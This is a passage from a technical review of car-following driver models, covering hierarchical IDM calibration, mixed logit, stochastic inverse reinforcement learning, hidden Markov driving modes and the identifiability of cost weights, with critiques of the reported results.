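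Independent errors largely cancel out over time. With errors of 0.2 m/s² drawn five times a second, a simulated driver's speed drifts by about 0.15 m/s in three seconds. If errors of the same size are correlated over time, with a length scale of 1.5 s, the drift is about 0.52 m/s. A model with independent noise can therefore produce accelerations that are too jittery and speeds that stay too close to the IDM's prediction.

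Zhang and Sun tested three-second forecasts for one car driver and one truck driver. The table gives the root-mean-square errors:

| Model | Car: speed (m/s) | Car: gap (m) | Truck: speed (m/s) | Truck: gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, independent errors | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Pooled, correlated errors | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Hierarchical, independent errors | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
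| Hierarchical, correlated errors | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Individual, correlated errors | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Compared with the first row, correlated errors reduced the speed error by 43% for the car and 33% for the truck. Giving drivers their own parameters helped about equally, reducing it by 39% and 38%. For the gap, correlated errors helped about twice as much as letting drivers differ. Once the errors were correlated, letting drivers differ still cut the speed errors by more than 40%, but it reduced the gap error by only another 7% for the car and 13% for the truck.

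The last two rows are nearly the same, so this test shows no advantage of a hierarchical fit over individual fits. It was unlikely to show one, because both drivers were among the 20 whose data Zhang and Sun used for calibration, and each had at least 50 seconds of driving. A hierarchical model should help most with drivers who have very little data.

The fitted length scale is also limited because the fit cannot detect a correlation that lasts longer than four seconds. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of time steps, so Zhang and Sun cut each recording into four-second pieces and treated them as independent. For a 50-second recording, this reduces the computing time by a factor of about 150. In the experiment with repeated drives, the errors were still clearly correlated after five seconds, so real deviations may last considerably longer than in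 Zhang and Sun's model.

### A test on new drivers

Markov chain Monte Carlo is also slow when there are many drivers. Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, trained a neural network to estimate the posterior instead. They simulated many trajectories with known IDM parameters and trained the network to infer from each trajectory a distribution over the parameters that could have produced it. After training, the network can compute a driver's posterior in a single pass from 15 seconds of that driver's recording.

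They tested it on HighD drivers whom they had kept out of the training data, with ten-second simulations. These are the errors in the gap:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.96 m | 3.38 m |
| Driver-specific | 2.63 m | 2.46 m |

Here driver-specific parameters reduced the gap error by 33%, and correlated errors reduced it by 15%. For speed, driver-specific parameters reduced the error by 40%, while correlated errors did not help. In Zhang and Sun's test, by contrast, correlated errors improved gap forecasts more than driver-specific parameters did. The longer forecast may explain the difference. A deviation that fades within a few seconds is very useful for predicting the next three seconds but much less useful for the next ten, whereas a driver's preferred headway matters throughout.

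The comparison somewhat favours the driver-specific models, because they used 15 seconds of each test driver's own motion and the pooled models used none. Kong and colleagues did not include a hierarchical model, so the test shows the value of fitting parameters to each driver but not of estimating a population distribution as well.

### Cost weights that vary across people

Cost functions can also have two levels. Economists have used such a model of choice, called mixed logit, since 1980. It uses the logit formula, the economists' counterpart of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but lets the weights vary across people.

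McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, set out the general form. With cost weights $w$ and a population distribution $g(w)$, the probability of a driver's $n$ recorded trajectories is

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) = \int \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{-w\cdot f(\xi_i)}}{Z_i(w)}\right] g(w)\,dw.$$

The bracket contains the probability of all the trajectories for a driver with weights $w$. The integral averages this probability over the weights that drivers might have.

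The product has to be inside the integral because the same person made all $n$ choices. In the earlier merging example, this correctly predicts that 79% of drivers make the same choice at two merges. Averaging over drivers separately for each merge would predict 50%, the same as the pooled model.

The groups in the previous section are a special case of this formula, in which $g(w)$ allows only a few sets of weights. Economists call a model of this kind a latent class model.

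A distribution of weights can reveal differences between people that the mean does not. The textbook chapter *Individual-Level Parameters* (Train, 2003) describes a study of how anglers choose fishing sites. Some like a site with a campground because they can stay overnight, and others dislike the noise and crowds. The estimated weight on campgrounds had a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655. This distribution implies that 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them, many of them strongly, whereas the mean alone suggests that anglers hardly care.

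Train then estimates where in the distribution a particular angler lies by combining the population distribution with that person's choices, as in the headway example. If an angler picks a site with a campground over an otherwise identical site without one, the probability that this person likes campgrounds rises from 53% to about 77%. After three such choices in a row, it is about 94%.

Researchers use mixed logit partly because they seldom have enough choices per person to fit a separate model for each person, according to CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, the documentation for a statistics package.

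The formula is also very flexible. McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate as closely as one likes the choice probabilities of any model in which people maximise a utility that is partly hidden from the researcher. But the proof allows the modeller to add new features, and it gives no practical guide to choosing the features or the population distribution. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the fitted distribution describes real tastes. McFadden and Train say that the weights may represent differences in taste or may simply be a flexible way to approximate people's choices.

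Applying the method to driving takes a lot of computation. The integral usually has no exact solution, so researchers draw many sets of weights from $g(w)$ and average the results. For continuous trajectories, they also have to approximate the normalising term $Z_i(w)$, which is different for every set of weights. With 1,000 draws, they need 1,000 approximations for each recording.

Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, learned a distribution of costs for drivers' route choices. They simulated drivers on a grid of roads. Each driver had randomly drawn costs for the road segments and always took the route with the lowest total cost. The learning program was given only the features of the roads and the share of drivers who used each segment. In new road networks, it reproduced the shares more accurately than four other methods, including maximum-entropy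 IRL.

This shows that a program can recover a population distribution without data on who made which trip. But trips without driver labels, like recordings that show each car only once, cannot be used to tell whether the variation is between drivers or within each driver's own trips. The simulated drivers also had no action noise, so the simulation did not test whether the program could separate inconsistent driving from varied preferences.

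### Why parameters must be drawn together

To simulate a driver, the modeller has to draw a complete set of parameters. Drawing each parameter separately, such as the headway from the distribution of headways and the desired speed from the distribution of desired speeds, can produce drivers unlike any in the data.

There are two reasons. The first is that a recording often determines a combination of parameters better than it determines each one. Zhang and Sun's two fits for the car driver, with independent errors, are a good example:

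| Fit | Desired speed | Headway | Standstill distance | Gap at a steady 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15.6 m/s | 2.51 s | 2.8 m | 30.7 m |
| Hierarchical | 29.6 m/s | 2.83 s | 3.3 m | 31.8 m |

The desired speeds are very different because the recordings contained only stop-and-go traffic, the same problem as with two of the Stuttgart drivers. But the IDM keeps a longer gap when the desired speed is lower, so a shorter headway compensates and the two fits predict almost the same gap. Combining the desired speed from the first row with the headway and standstill distance from the second gives a gap of 34.7 m, and the opposite combination gives 28.1 m. Both are outside the range of the original fits.

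This also explains why shrinkage can look odd in a model with several parameters. The typical headway in the hierarchical fit was 0.98 s, but this driver's estimate moved away from it, from 2.51 to 2.83 s, because it had to compensate for the much higher desired speed.

Second, traits can go together. Suppose half of drivers keep short headways and accelerate hard, while the other half keep long headways and accelerate gently. If a simulation draws headway and acceleration independently, half of its drivers will have a combination that no real driver has, even though the distribution of each parameter is right.

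In *Correlated Parameters in Driving Behavior Models*, Kim and Mahmassani fitted three parameters to each driver in the NGSIM data and found statistically significant correlations between them. Such correlations can arise because traits go together across people or because fitting errors compensate for each other. A hierarchical model can in principle distinguish the two causes. Its matrix $\Sigma$ describes which traits go together across people, and each driver's posterior describes which combinations of parameter values explain that driver's recording equally well.

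Drawing the parameters together is simple once the model has been fitted. For a new driver, the program draws all five at once from the population distribution, using $\Sigma$. For a driver in the data, it picks one complete parameter set from the Markov chain's output.

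## How can a model represent one driver who does not always drive the same way?

A hierarchical model gives each driver one fixed set of parameters. If someone follows closely on Monday and leaves a long gap on Tuesday, the model assigns that person a headway somewhere in between and treats each day's difference from it as noise. This averages away differences within one driver, as a single average cost function does between drivers. To avoid this, a model must let a driver's parameters change over time and include a rule for how often and why they change.

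### A new cost function every three seconds

The most direct approach is to fit a separate cost function to each short stretch of driving. Ozkan and colleagues do this in a method that they call stochastic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They cut each trip into three-second segments and each segment into three one-second pieces. Then they sort the segments into three driving conditions. Every condition has a feature for acceleration and one for deviation from a desired speed, but the other features differ:

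| Condition | Definition | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Steady following | Headway under 6 s, inverse time to collision under 0.05 per second | Relative speed, squared deviation from a desired gap |
| Free motion | Headway of at least 6 s, not closing in, gap of at least 35 m, speed of at least 5 m/s | $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the gap in metres |
| Unsteady following | Everything else | Relative speed, squared deviation from a 5 m gap |

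The inverse time to collision is the closing speed divided by the gap. At a gap of 20 m, following counts as steady if the car is closing at less than 1 m/s.

Free motion needs a minimum gap and speed because a long headway does not always mean an open road. A car moving through a jam at 1 m/s, 8 m behind the car ahead, has a headway of 8 s. Ozkan and colleagues chose the two limits by sorting the long-headway segments into two clusters. *Distributed Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Human-Leading Heavy-Duty Truck Platoon* (Ozkan and Ma, 2022) applied the method to a truck driver, with the limits changed to 50 m and 8 m/s.

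The gap feature for free motion is practically useless as written, because $e^{-d}$ is less than $10^{-15}$ at 35 m. Its weight has no effect on the driving unless the program rescales the feature.

The program then fits a separate set of weights to each segment, using the same loop as Ozkan and Ma's cruise-control model. Each step compares the average features of the lowest-cost curves for the three one-second pieces with the driver's own average, and adjusts the weights:

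$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{f^* - \tilde f}{\lVert f^* - \tilde f\rVert}.$$

Here $f^*$ is the average for the lowest-cost curves and $\tilde f$ is the driver's.

Dividing by the length of the difference makes every step the same size, $\eta$, however badly the features match. The step size starts at 0.2 and halves after every five steps, so the weights can move at most $5 \times (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + \dots) = 2$ from where they started. Ozkan and colleagues report that the weights settle after about 30 steps. By then the steps have shrunk to about 0.003, so the weights would settle even if the features did not match.

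### How much can three seconds reveal?

Each set of three or four weights is estimated from three seconds of driving, and very little can happen in each one-second piece. If one driver holds a steady speed for a second and another accelerates at 1 m/s², their gaps differ by only half a metre at the end. Such a piece contains some information about how much a driver minds accelerating but hardly any about how much the gap matters to them.

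The definition of the desired gap makes this worse. In steady following, it is $\tau v + 5$ m, and Ozkan and colleagues set $\tau$ to the driver's average headway in each one-second piece. But headway times speed is roughly the driver's actual gap, so the desired gap is always about 5 m longer than the actual one. The gap feature therefore has almost the same value whether a driver follows at 10 m or 40 m. The difference between close and distant following, which is probably the most important way a driver varies, is captured by $\tau$ instead of the weights.

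As in the cruise-control model, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the driving they describe. Two segments whose weights differ only in overall size therefore add to the apparent variation, even though they describe identical driving.

Ozkan and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded trajectory may not be optimal for any combination of their features. In that case, the fitted weights partly reflect whatever the features leave out, so they will vary more than the driver's preferences do, like the individual headway fits in the previous section.

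### Turning the weights into a distribution

The fits produce many weight sets for each condition. To simulate new driving, the program needs a distribution from which to draw similar sets. It can't draw each weight separately because the weights depend on one another, and a bell curve would not suit them because their distributions have different shapes.

A copula solves both problems by describing how the weights vary together separately from how each one varies on its own. Suppose that in one segment the acceleration weight is higher than in 90% of segments and the gap weight is higher than in 20%. The program replaces the two weights with the percentiles 0.9 and 0.2. It does the same for every segment, using a smoothed version of each weight's distribution. The percentiles don't depend on the weights' units or the shapes of their distributions, so the only pattern left is which percentiles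 occur together.

The program then fits a formula to this pattern. In a t-copula, the probability that every percentile is below given values $u_1, \dots, u_n$ is

$$C(u_1,\dots,u_n) = t_{\nu,R}\!\left(t_\nu^{-1}(u_1),\,\dots,\,t_\nu^{-1}(u_n)\right).$$

Here $t_\nu$ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the normal, and $t_{\nu,R}$ is the version for several variables. A smaller $\nu$ makes the tails heavier, and the matrix $R$ contains a correlation for each pair of weights. To produce a new set of weights, the program draws one percentile for each weight from this formula and converts the percentiles back into weights.

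The heavy tails matter when unusual values tend to occur together. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.5 and $\nu$ is 4. If one weight is extremely high, the chance that the other is equally extreme approaches 25% as we look further into the tail. With a copula based on the normal curve, it would approach zero.

However, a t-copula has only one correlation for each pair of weights. If the driver had two distinct moods, each with a typical set of weights, some draws would mix weights from one mood with weights from the other.

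### One driver, 270 trips

Ozkan and colleagues collected their data in a driving simulator with a seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three curved monitors. The driver followed another car in a single lane through nine scenarios, each with a different speed profile for the lead car, and drove each scenario 30 times, for a total of 270 trips. For each scenario, the researchers randomly chose 25 trips for fitting and kept the other five for testing.

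They then simulated each scenario 50 times. For each segment, the program draws weights for the current driving condition and finds the acceleration with the lowest cost. They compared the results with a deterministic model that has one cost function:

| Model | Speed error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of cost functions | 1.43 m/s | 0.56 m/s² |
| One cost function | 1.88 m/s | 0.77 m/s² |

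The stochastic model's errors are 24% lower for speed and 27% lower for acceleration than those of the model with one average cost function. Ozkan and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of cost functions, which they say captures the variety in the driver's behaviour better than an average can.

The paper describes the trips as those of "the driver". *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* (Ozkan and Ma, 2022), a follow-up with the same design, states explicitly that the same driver repeated every scenario. The distribution therefore describes variation within one person. It does not show how drivers differ from each other, or whether other people vary as much as this one.

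The repeated trips are a strength of the design, since the leader does the same thing in all 30 runs of a scenario and differences between the runs must come from the driver. But the method does not use this strength, because it pools all the segments from one driving condition, whichever scenario they came from. The leader might be braking in one unsteady segment and pulling away in another, and the fitted weights could differ only because the features describe one of these situations badly. Comparing the weights at the same moment of the same scenario across runs would show much better how much the driver varied.

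The reported errors don't show whether the simulated variation is realistic either, because they appear to compare the average of the simulated trips with the average of the real ones. Suppose the driver brakes at 2 m/s² for the first two seconds in half the runs, and in the other half waits two seconds and then brakes equally hard for two seconds. The average deceleration is then 1 m/s² for four seconds. A deterministic model that always braked this way would have zero error, although the driver never does.

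Averaging also gives the stochastic model an advantage. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the squared error of an average equals the mean squared error of the individual runs minus the variance between them. If the simulated speeds had a standard deviation of 1.22 m/s around their average, a typical simulated trip would be 1.88 m/s from the real average, no closer than the deterministic model. Ozkan and colleagues plot the simulated and real trips for one scenario. The simulated trips vary, but the paper doesn't report whether the amount of variation is right.

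### Were the two models otherwise the same?

The single-cost model, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Driver Behavior Analysis and Fuel Economy Assessment* (Ozkan, 2020), describes each driver's style with one weighted sum of features. Ozkan and colleagues say they trained it on three-second segments, the same length as in the new model, but they do not say which features it had or whether it also sorted the segments by driving condition.

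The closest guide is Ozkan and Ma's cruise-control model, which uses nearly the same algorithm with one cost function. If the baseline resembled it, the two models differed in several ways:

| | Cruise-control model | Stochastic model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving conditions | All treated alike | Three, with different features |
| Headway in the desired gap | Driver's shortest | Average in each one-second piece |
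| Desired speed | Driver's highest speed in the segment | Leader's highest speed in the piece |
| Length of each fitted curve | 3 s | 1 s |
| Weights | One set for all segments | A new set for each segment |

Only the last row concerns the distribution of cost functions. The others could also reduce the error, especially the sorting into conditions, because driving on an open road and closing in on a slow car require different features in the model, even if the driver's preferences never change.

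A fairer baseline would use the same three conditions, features and headways as the stochastic model, but one fixed set of weights for each condition. Comparing the two models would show what the distribution of weights adds. Without that comparison, the result supports the stochastic model as a whole over an older model, but varying the weights could account for all, some or none of the improvement.

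The follow-up reports lower errors, 1.28 m/s for speed and 0.51 m/s² for acceleration. It uses longer, 12-second segments, which should make the weights more reliable, and lets the driver's planning horizon vary. But Ozkan and Ma also rescaled the features and went back to the driver's shortest headway, so the lower errors could come from any of these changes. They did not include a single-cost model.

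### Moods last longer than three seconds

The fitted distribution does not capture the order of the segments, and each draw in a simulation is independent of the last. A simulated driver can therefore be relaxed for three seconds, impatient for the next three and then relaxed again, although real drivers can be in a hurry for a whole trip.

Independent draws make a simulated driver too changeable within a trip and too consistent from one trip to the next. In an earlier example, a driver's average headway varied from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.2 s, and the headway varied by the same amount within each trip. Suppose a simulation reproduces the total variation but draws a new headway every three seconds. A one-minute trip then contains 20 independent draws, whose deviations largely cancel out, so the trip averages have a standard deviation of only 0.06 s. About 7% of the driver's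 real trips would have an average headway at least 0.3 s shorter than usual, compared with about one in a million simulated trips.

A model can give the driver a memory with a hidden Markov model. At each moment the driver is in one of several modes, such as following cautiously or seeking speed, which the data do not show directly. The probability of each mode at the next moment depends on the current mode. Zhang and colleagues combine this idea with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) by giving each mode its own IDM parameters:

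$$P(z_t = k \mid z_{t-1} = j) = \pi_{jk}, \qquad \dot v_t = a_{\text{IDM}}(s_t, v_t, \Delta v_t;\ \theta_{z_t}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $z_t$ is the mode at time $t$, $\pi_{jk}$ is the probability of going from mode $j$ to mode $k$, and $\theta_{z_t}$ contains the parameters of the current mode. The size of the error $\varepsilon_t$ also differs between modes.

A driving mode persists if the driver is very likely to stay in it at each time step. With five time steps a second and a 99% chance of staying at each step, a mode lasts 20 seconds on average. If there are two equally common modes, both with this chance of staying, the correlation between the modes at two moments five seconds apart is 0.60. If the model instead drew a new mode independently every three seconds, that correlation would be zero.

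The way modes end is less realistic. The chance of leaving a mode is the same at every step, so a driver who has just started braking is as likely to stop braking as one who has been braking for ten seconds. Even when modes last 20 seconds on average, about 5% end within a second. Zhang and colleagues mention a variant, the hidden semi-Markov model, that gives each mode its own distribution of durations.

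### Five modes on a German motorway

Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to 100 pairs of vehicles from the HighD drone recordings, each with more than 50 seconds of following. They estimated the parameters, the transition probabilities and the sequence of modes together. The table compares a single set of IDM parameters with five modes. The last column shows the gap the IDM keeps at a steady 5 m/s, calculated from the fitted parameters.

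| Mode | Headway | Maximum acceleration | Error | Gap at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One set for everything* | 0.86 s | 0.14 m/s² | 0.40 m/s² | 7.0 m |
| Cautious following | 1.60 s | 0.13 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² | 12.3 m |
| Aggressive following | 0.44 s | 0.90 m/s² | 0.33 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| Congested cruising | 3.09 s | 0.07 m/s² | 0.23 m/s² | 26.2 m |
| Steady following | 0.90 s | 0.37 m/s² | 0.08 m/s² | 6.7 m |
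| High-speed seeking | 0.71 s | 0.62 m/s² | 0.11 m/s² | 4.7 m |

Averaging gives the single parameter set a maximum acceleration of 0.14 m/s², about a tenth of the usual recommendation. At that limit, a car would need more than a minute to reach 10 m/s from a standstill. Drivers accelerate harder than that, but they respond to similar situations in different ways, and a model with one set of parameters can fit these conflicting responses only by barely responding at all. Three of the five modes have a much higher maximum acceleration.

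The error is also smaller in every mode than with the single set. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because the program chooses the mode at each moment partly from the acceleration to be explained and from what the driver did afterwards. This is a sensible way to interpret a recording, but someone predicting the next few seconds would not have that information. Zhang and colleagues do not report errors for held-out drivers, so it isn't clear how much the modes would improve a forecast.

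Zhang and colleagues also chose the number of modes themselves. With only two, the program found a fast mode with short gaps and a slow mode with long ones, which they judged too coarse. Their review describes related models that infer the number of modes from the data.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a driver moves between cautious following, congested cruising and steady following over about a minute, as the traffic goes from flowing freely to stop-and-go. Another driver stays in the two most aggressive modes throughout. The second driver might be an aggressive person, but the model cannot represent that, because all 100 drivers share the same five modes and transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also define the modes as temporary states rather than lasting traits. In a simulation, every driver would eventually spend the same share of time in each mode, given the same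 traffic.

### Is it the driver or the traffic?

Drivers slow down in a jam without becoming more cautious. Zhang and colleagues try to separate the driver from the situation by using a second hidden variable for the traffic. It also has five states, each with a typical speed, closing speed and gap. In the "dense traffic" state, for example, the average speed is 3.7 m/s and the average gap is 6.9 m.

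The driver's mode alone determines the IDM parameters. Traffic affects the driving indirectly, by changing which mode is likely to come next. Zhang and colleagues describe mode and traffic as independent, but their model has one table of transition probabilities for all 25 combinations of the two, so it can represent a driver who tends to become aggressive in a jam.

The separation is not complete, however, because the model infers the traffic state partly from the gap, which the driver chooses. If two drivers are in the same slow queue, and one keeps 7 m to the car ahead while the other keeps 39 m, the model would probably put the first in dense traffic and the second in "gradual dissipation", a state with an average gap of 39 m that is supposed to represent congestion clearing. The model would then treat part of the difference in how they drive as a difference in traffic.

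Congested cruising has the opposite problem. It is treated as a mode of the driver, with a desired speed of 11 m/s, or 41 km/h. Hardly anyone wants to drive that slowly on a German motorway, so this is more likely the speed of the queue. Measurements that don't depend on the driver, such as the average speed in the neighbouring lanes, would define the traffic states more clearly.

### When driving gets too difficult

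Hidden modes describe when a driver's behavior changes, but not why. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (Kashifi, 2025) proposes a cause based on the psychologist Ray Fuller's theory that drivers keep the difficulty of driving within limits they can tolerate. When driving becomes too demanding, they slow down or drop back.

Kashifi measures difficulty by "task saturation", $vT/s$, which is the driver's desired headway divided by the actual one. Someone who wants a headway of 1.2 s but has only 1.0 s has a saturation of 1.2. The model takes the lowest of three accelerations:

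$$\dot v = a\,\min\!\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4,\quad 1-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2,\quad 1-\frac{1}{1-r}\left(\frac{vT}{s}\right)^{\gamma}\right].$$

The first applies on an open road and the second in ordinary car-following. Together they form IDM+, an existing variant of the IDM. The third is new and represents how the driver adapts to a difficult task. Here $r$ is the driver's risk sensitivity, between 0 and 0.9, and $\gamma$ determines how sharply the driver reacts.

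Risk sensitivity stays constant during a trip. What changes is the saturation, and when it is high enough, the third term takes over. In steady driving below the desired speed, the gap is the larger of $s_0 + vT$ and $vT/(1-r)^{1/\gamma}$. (Kashifi's own version of the second expression leaves out $\gamma$ and is correct only when $\gamma = 1$.) Suppose two drivers both have a desired headway of 1.2 s, a standstill distance of 2 m and a $\gamma$ of 3:

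| | Gap at 2 m/s | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking driver ($r = 0.2$) | 4.4 m | 26 m |
| Risk-averse driver ($r = 0.8$) | 4.4 m | 41 m |

The two drivers behave identically in a jam but very differently in fast traffic. The risk-averse driver seems to become more cautious as traffic speeds up, although none of that driver's parameters has changed.

### Drivers on the phone

Kashifi tested the model on simulator data from 32 people who each drove the same stretch of city street twice, once normally and once while talking on a handheld phone. A second test used 396 pairs of vehicles from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80. These are the errors in the gap for validation drivers, whose data Kashifi kept out of the calibration:

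| | IDM+ | With adaptation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, normal driving | 3.63 m | 2.63 m | 28% |
| Simulator, on the phone | 3.21 m | 2.32 m | 28% |
| Interstate 80 | 5.32 m | 4.81 m | 10% |

The new model did better each time, but Kashifi doesn't explain which parameters were used for the validation drivers. If the parameters were newly fitted to each of those drivers, the new model's two additional parameters would account for some of the improvement. If they were fitted to other drivers, the results would be more impressive.

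The phone experiment is useful for studying within-driver variation because the same people drove both normally and while on the phone. But the formula for task saturation contains only speed, gap and desired headway, so a phone call does not increase the calculated saturation. Kashifi instead fitted the model separately to each condition. On the phone, average desired headway rose from 1.29 to 1.55 s, while average risk sensitivity barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.60. The refitted parameters therefore contain much of the adaptation that the model is meant to explain. A stronger test would fit each person's parameters to the normal drive, add a fixed amount of demand for the phone call, and predict the phone drive.

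Drivers also reacted differently to being on the phone. One stayed in ordinary following during the normal drive, but switched to the adaptation term soon after the phone drive began and kept a longer gap. Another drove faster and closer to the car ahead while on the phone. Their fitted risk sensitivities, 0.63 and 0.51, are fairly close. Low risk sensitivity can explain why a driver doesn't drop back, but not why a driver moves closer.

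### What happens when the driver repeats a trip?

The three models differ most clearly in what they predict when the same person drives twice behind a leader who drives identically both times.

| | What changes | When it changes | Second trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozkan and colleagues | Cost weights | Every three seconds, at random | Different in detail, with a similar average |
| Zhang and colleagues | IDM parameters | At random, but modes tend to last | Different for many seconds at a time |
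| Kashifi | Which term sets the acceleration | When speed and gap make the task too difficult | Identical |

Kashifi's model is deterministic, so it can represent only the changes in driving that the situation causes. In the experiment with repeated runs behind an automated car, differences between runs by the same driver made up a quarter of the variance. Kashifi's model would not reproduce these differences unless the driver's parameters changed for each run. The other two models would produce differences between runs, but neither can represent a driver who is hurried for an entire long trip, because the weights or modes change many times along the way.

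A model could represent this by splitting a parameter such as the desired headway into three parts:

$$T_{\text{driver, trip, time}} = T_{\text{driver}} + u_{\text{trip}} + e_{\text{time}}.$$

A model can split a driver's headway into the driver's usual headway, a part that stays the same for one trip, and a part that changes within the trip, either through modes or through errors that fade over several seconds. This adds a trip level to the hierarchical model. To estimate that level, researchers need several trips by the same person, which HighD can't provide because its drones recorded each vehicle only once, on a short stretch of motorway.

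Ozkan and colleagues' 270 simulator trips are much better suited to this. With 30 runs of every scenario, they could measure how much the driver's average headway changed between runs and how much headway fluctuated within each run. If most of the variation were between runs, it would make more sense to draw the parameters once per trip than every three seconds. The data would still show only how one person varies over repeated runs of nine scenarios. Someone who drives the same scenario 30 times may drive differently because they get bored or learn what the leader will do, which are different reasons from being late for work.

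## Are the recovered differences really differences in preference?

Anything that changes how people drive can change the weights that a model fits to their driving, even if it doesn't change what they want. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, gives the example of a traveller who goes around a toll road. The traveller may dislike paying, have a child to drop off at school, not know the alternatives, or want to avoid congestion. The apparent detour may also be a gap in the GPS record. The review lists six such explanations and points out that an unrestricted reward model can absorb all of them.

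### The driver, the car and the road

A driver who keeps an unusually long gap presents the same problem. The most mundane explanation is chance. Individual fits to short recordings make drivers look more varied than they are, and shrinkage corrects this only on average. A direct check is to fit the model to each driver twice, on separate trips, and see whether the two sets of weights are more similar to each other than to other drivers' weights.

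If the differences pass that check, they are not due to chance, but traffic could still explain them, since someone who commutes at rush hour meets dense traffic on every trip. Researchers can include traffic in the model or compare only people who faced the same traffic.

The vehicle can also create a difference. At 20 m/s, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. If both drivers want to be able to stop when a car ahead brakes hard, the truck driver has to leave 15 m more. In a model that leaves out braking ability, the truck driver would appear more cautious. The study of 54 drivers by Abodo and colleagues removed this explanation by giving everyone the same vehicle.

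Perception works in the same way. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 1.0 s to react travels 10 m further before braking than one who takes 0.5 s, and so needs a time headway half a second longer to have the same margin of safety. A model can represent this with a separate reaction delay, as Khakpour and colleagues' model of urban intersections does, but the delay has to be estimated from something other than the gap, such as how soon the driver responds when the leader brakes.

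### Why only ratios of weights are comparable

Even with the same car, traffic and reactions, two drivers' weights may not be comparable number by number. Suppose that going first at a merge takes an acceleration of 2 m/s², while giving way means waiting 5 seconds. The cost has two features, squared acceleration with weight $w_a$ and waiting time with weight $w_t$. If $\sigma$ is the driver's noise level, the log-odds of going first are

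$$\frac{5\,w_t - 4\,w_a}{\sigma}.$$

Doubling both weights and $\sigma$ changes nothing, so no amount of data can reveal all three. Most models set $\sigma$ to 1 and report the weights that result:

| | $w_a$ | $w_t$ | Goes first | $w_t/w_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 88% | 1.6 |
| Driver B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 73% | 1.6 |
| Driver C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 95% | 3.2 |

Driver B may care half as much as driver A about both features, or may care just as much and be twice as erratic. Driver C seems to dislike waiting as much as A does, and accelerating half as much. But if C is twice as erratic as A, C dislikes accelerating as much as A does, and waiting twice as much.

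The ratio in the last column is the same under either reading, and an observer could check it by finding the acceleration at which a driver is equally likely to go first or give way. With a five-second wait, that acceleration is 2.8 m/s² for both A and B, and 4 m/s² for C. Economists compare people this way when they estimate the value of time, which is the ratio of the weight on time to the weight on money. To compare single weights, a researcher has to assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

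### Different costs, same driving

Finding the ratio takes more than one kind of merge, because the merge above gives only one number, the log-odds, for two unknown weights. With $\sigma$ set to 1, driver A's 88% fits $w_a = 0.5$ and $w_t = 0.8$, but it fits $w_a = 0$ and $w_t = 0.4$, or $w_a = 1$ and $w_t = 1.2$, equally well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) states the general rule that, in a fixed setting, the weights can't be recovered if the number of available actions minus one is smaller than the number of features.

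Testing on a shorter ramp, where going first requires an acceleration of 3 m/s², would distinguish the three explanations. They predict that A would go first 38%, 88% and 5% of the time, respectively.

If the reward can take any form, however, more data of the same kind never settle the matter. With ten situations and three actions in each, behaviour supplies 20 independent probabilities, while a reward for every action in every situation has 30 values. Rawat and Rust write out the rewards that remain indistinguishable:

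$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a] - h(s).$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\beta$ the discount on the future. The function $h$ can be anything that depends only on the situation. Suppose $h$ is the car's speed and there is no discounting. The new reward then adds a fixed amount for every m/s gained and subtracts the same amount for every m/s lost. These changes sum to zero over any trip that starts and ends at a standstill, so a driver who enjoys speeding up and dislikes slowing down to the same degree drives exactly like one who has neither feeling.

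*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that the reward can change freely in situations the driver never encounters. Researchers can still single out one reward by adding a condition, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes as choosing one representative from a set of equivalent rewards. The choice is a convention, and Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong choice can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in a new environment.

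Driver models with three or four fixed features mostly avoid this problem, because reweighting squared accelerations and gap errors can rarely produce the extra terms in the formula. But these models assume that the driver's cost is a weighted sum of those features, so the recovered weights are preferences only if that assumption is right.

### Desired speed in a traffic jam

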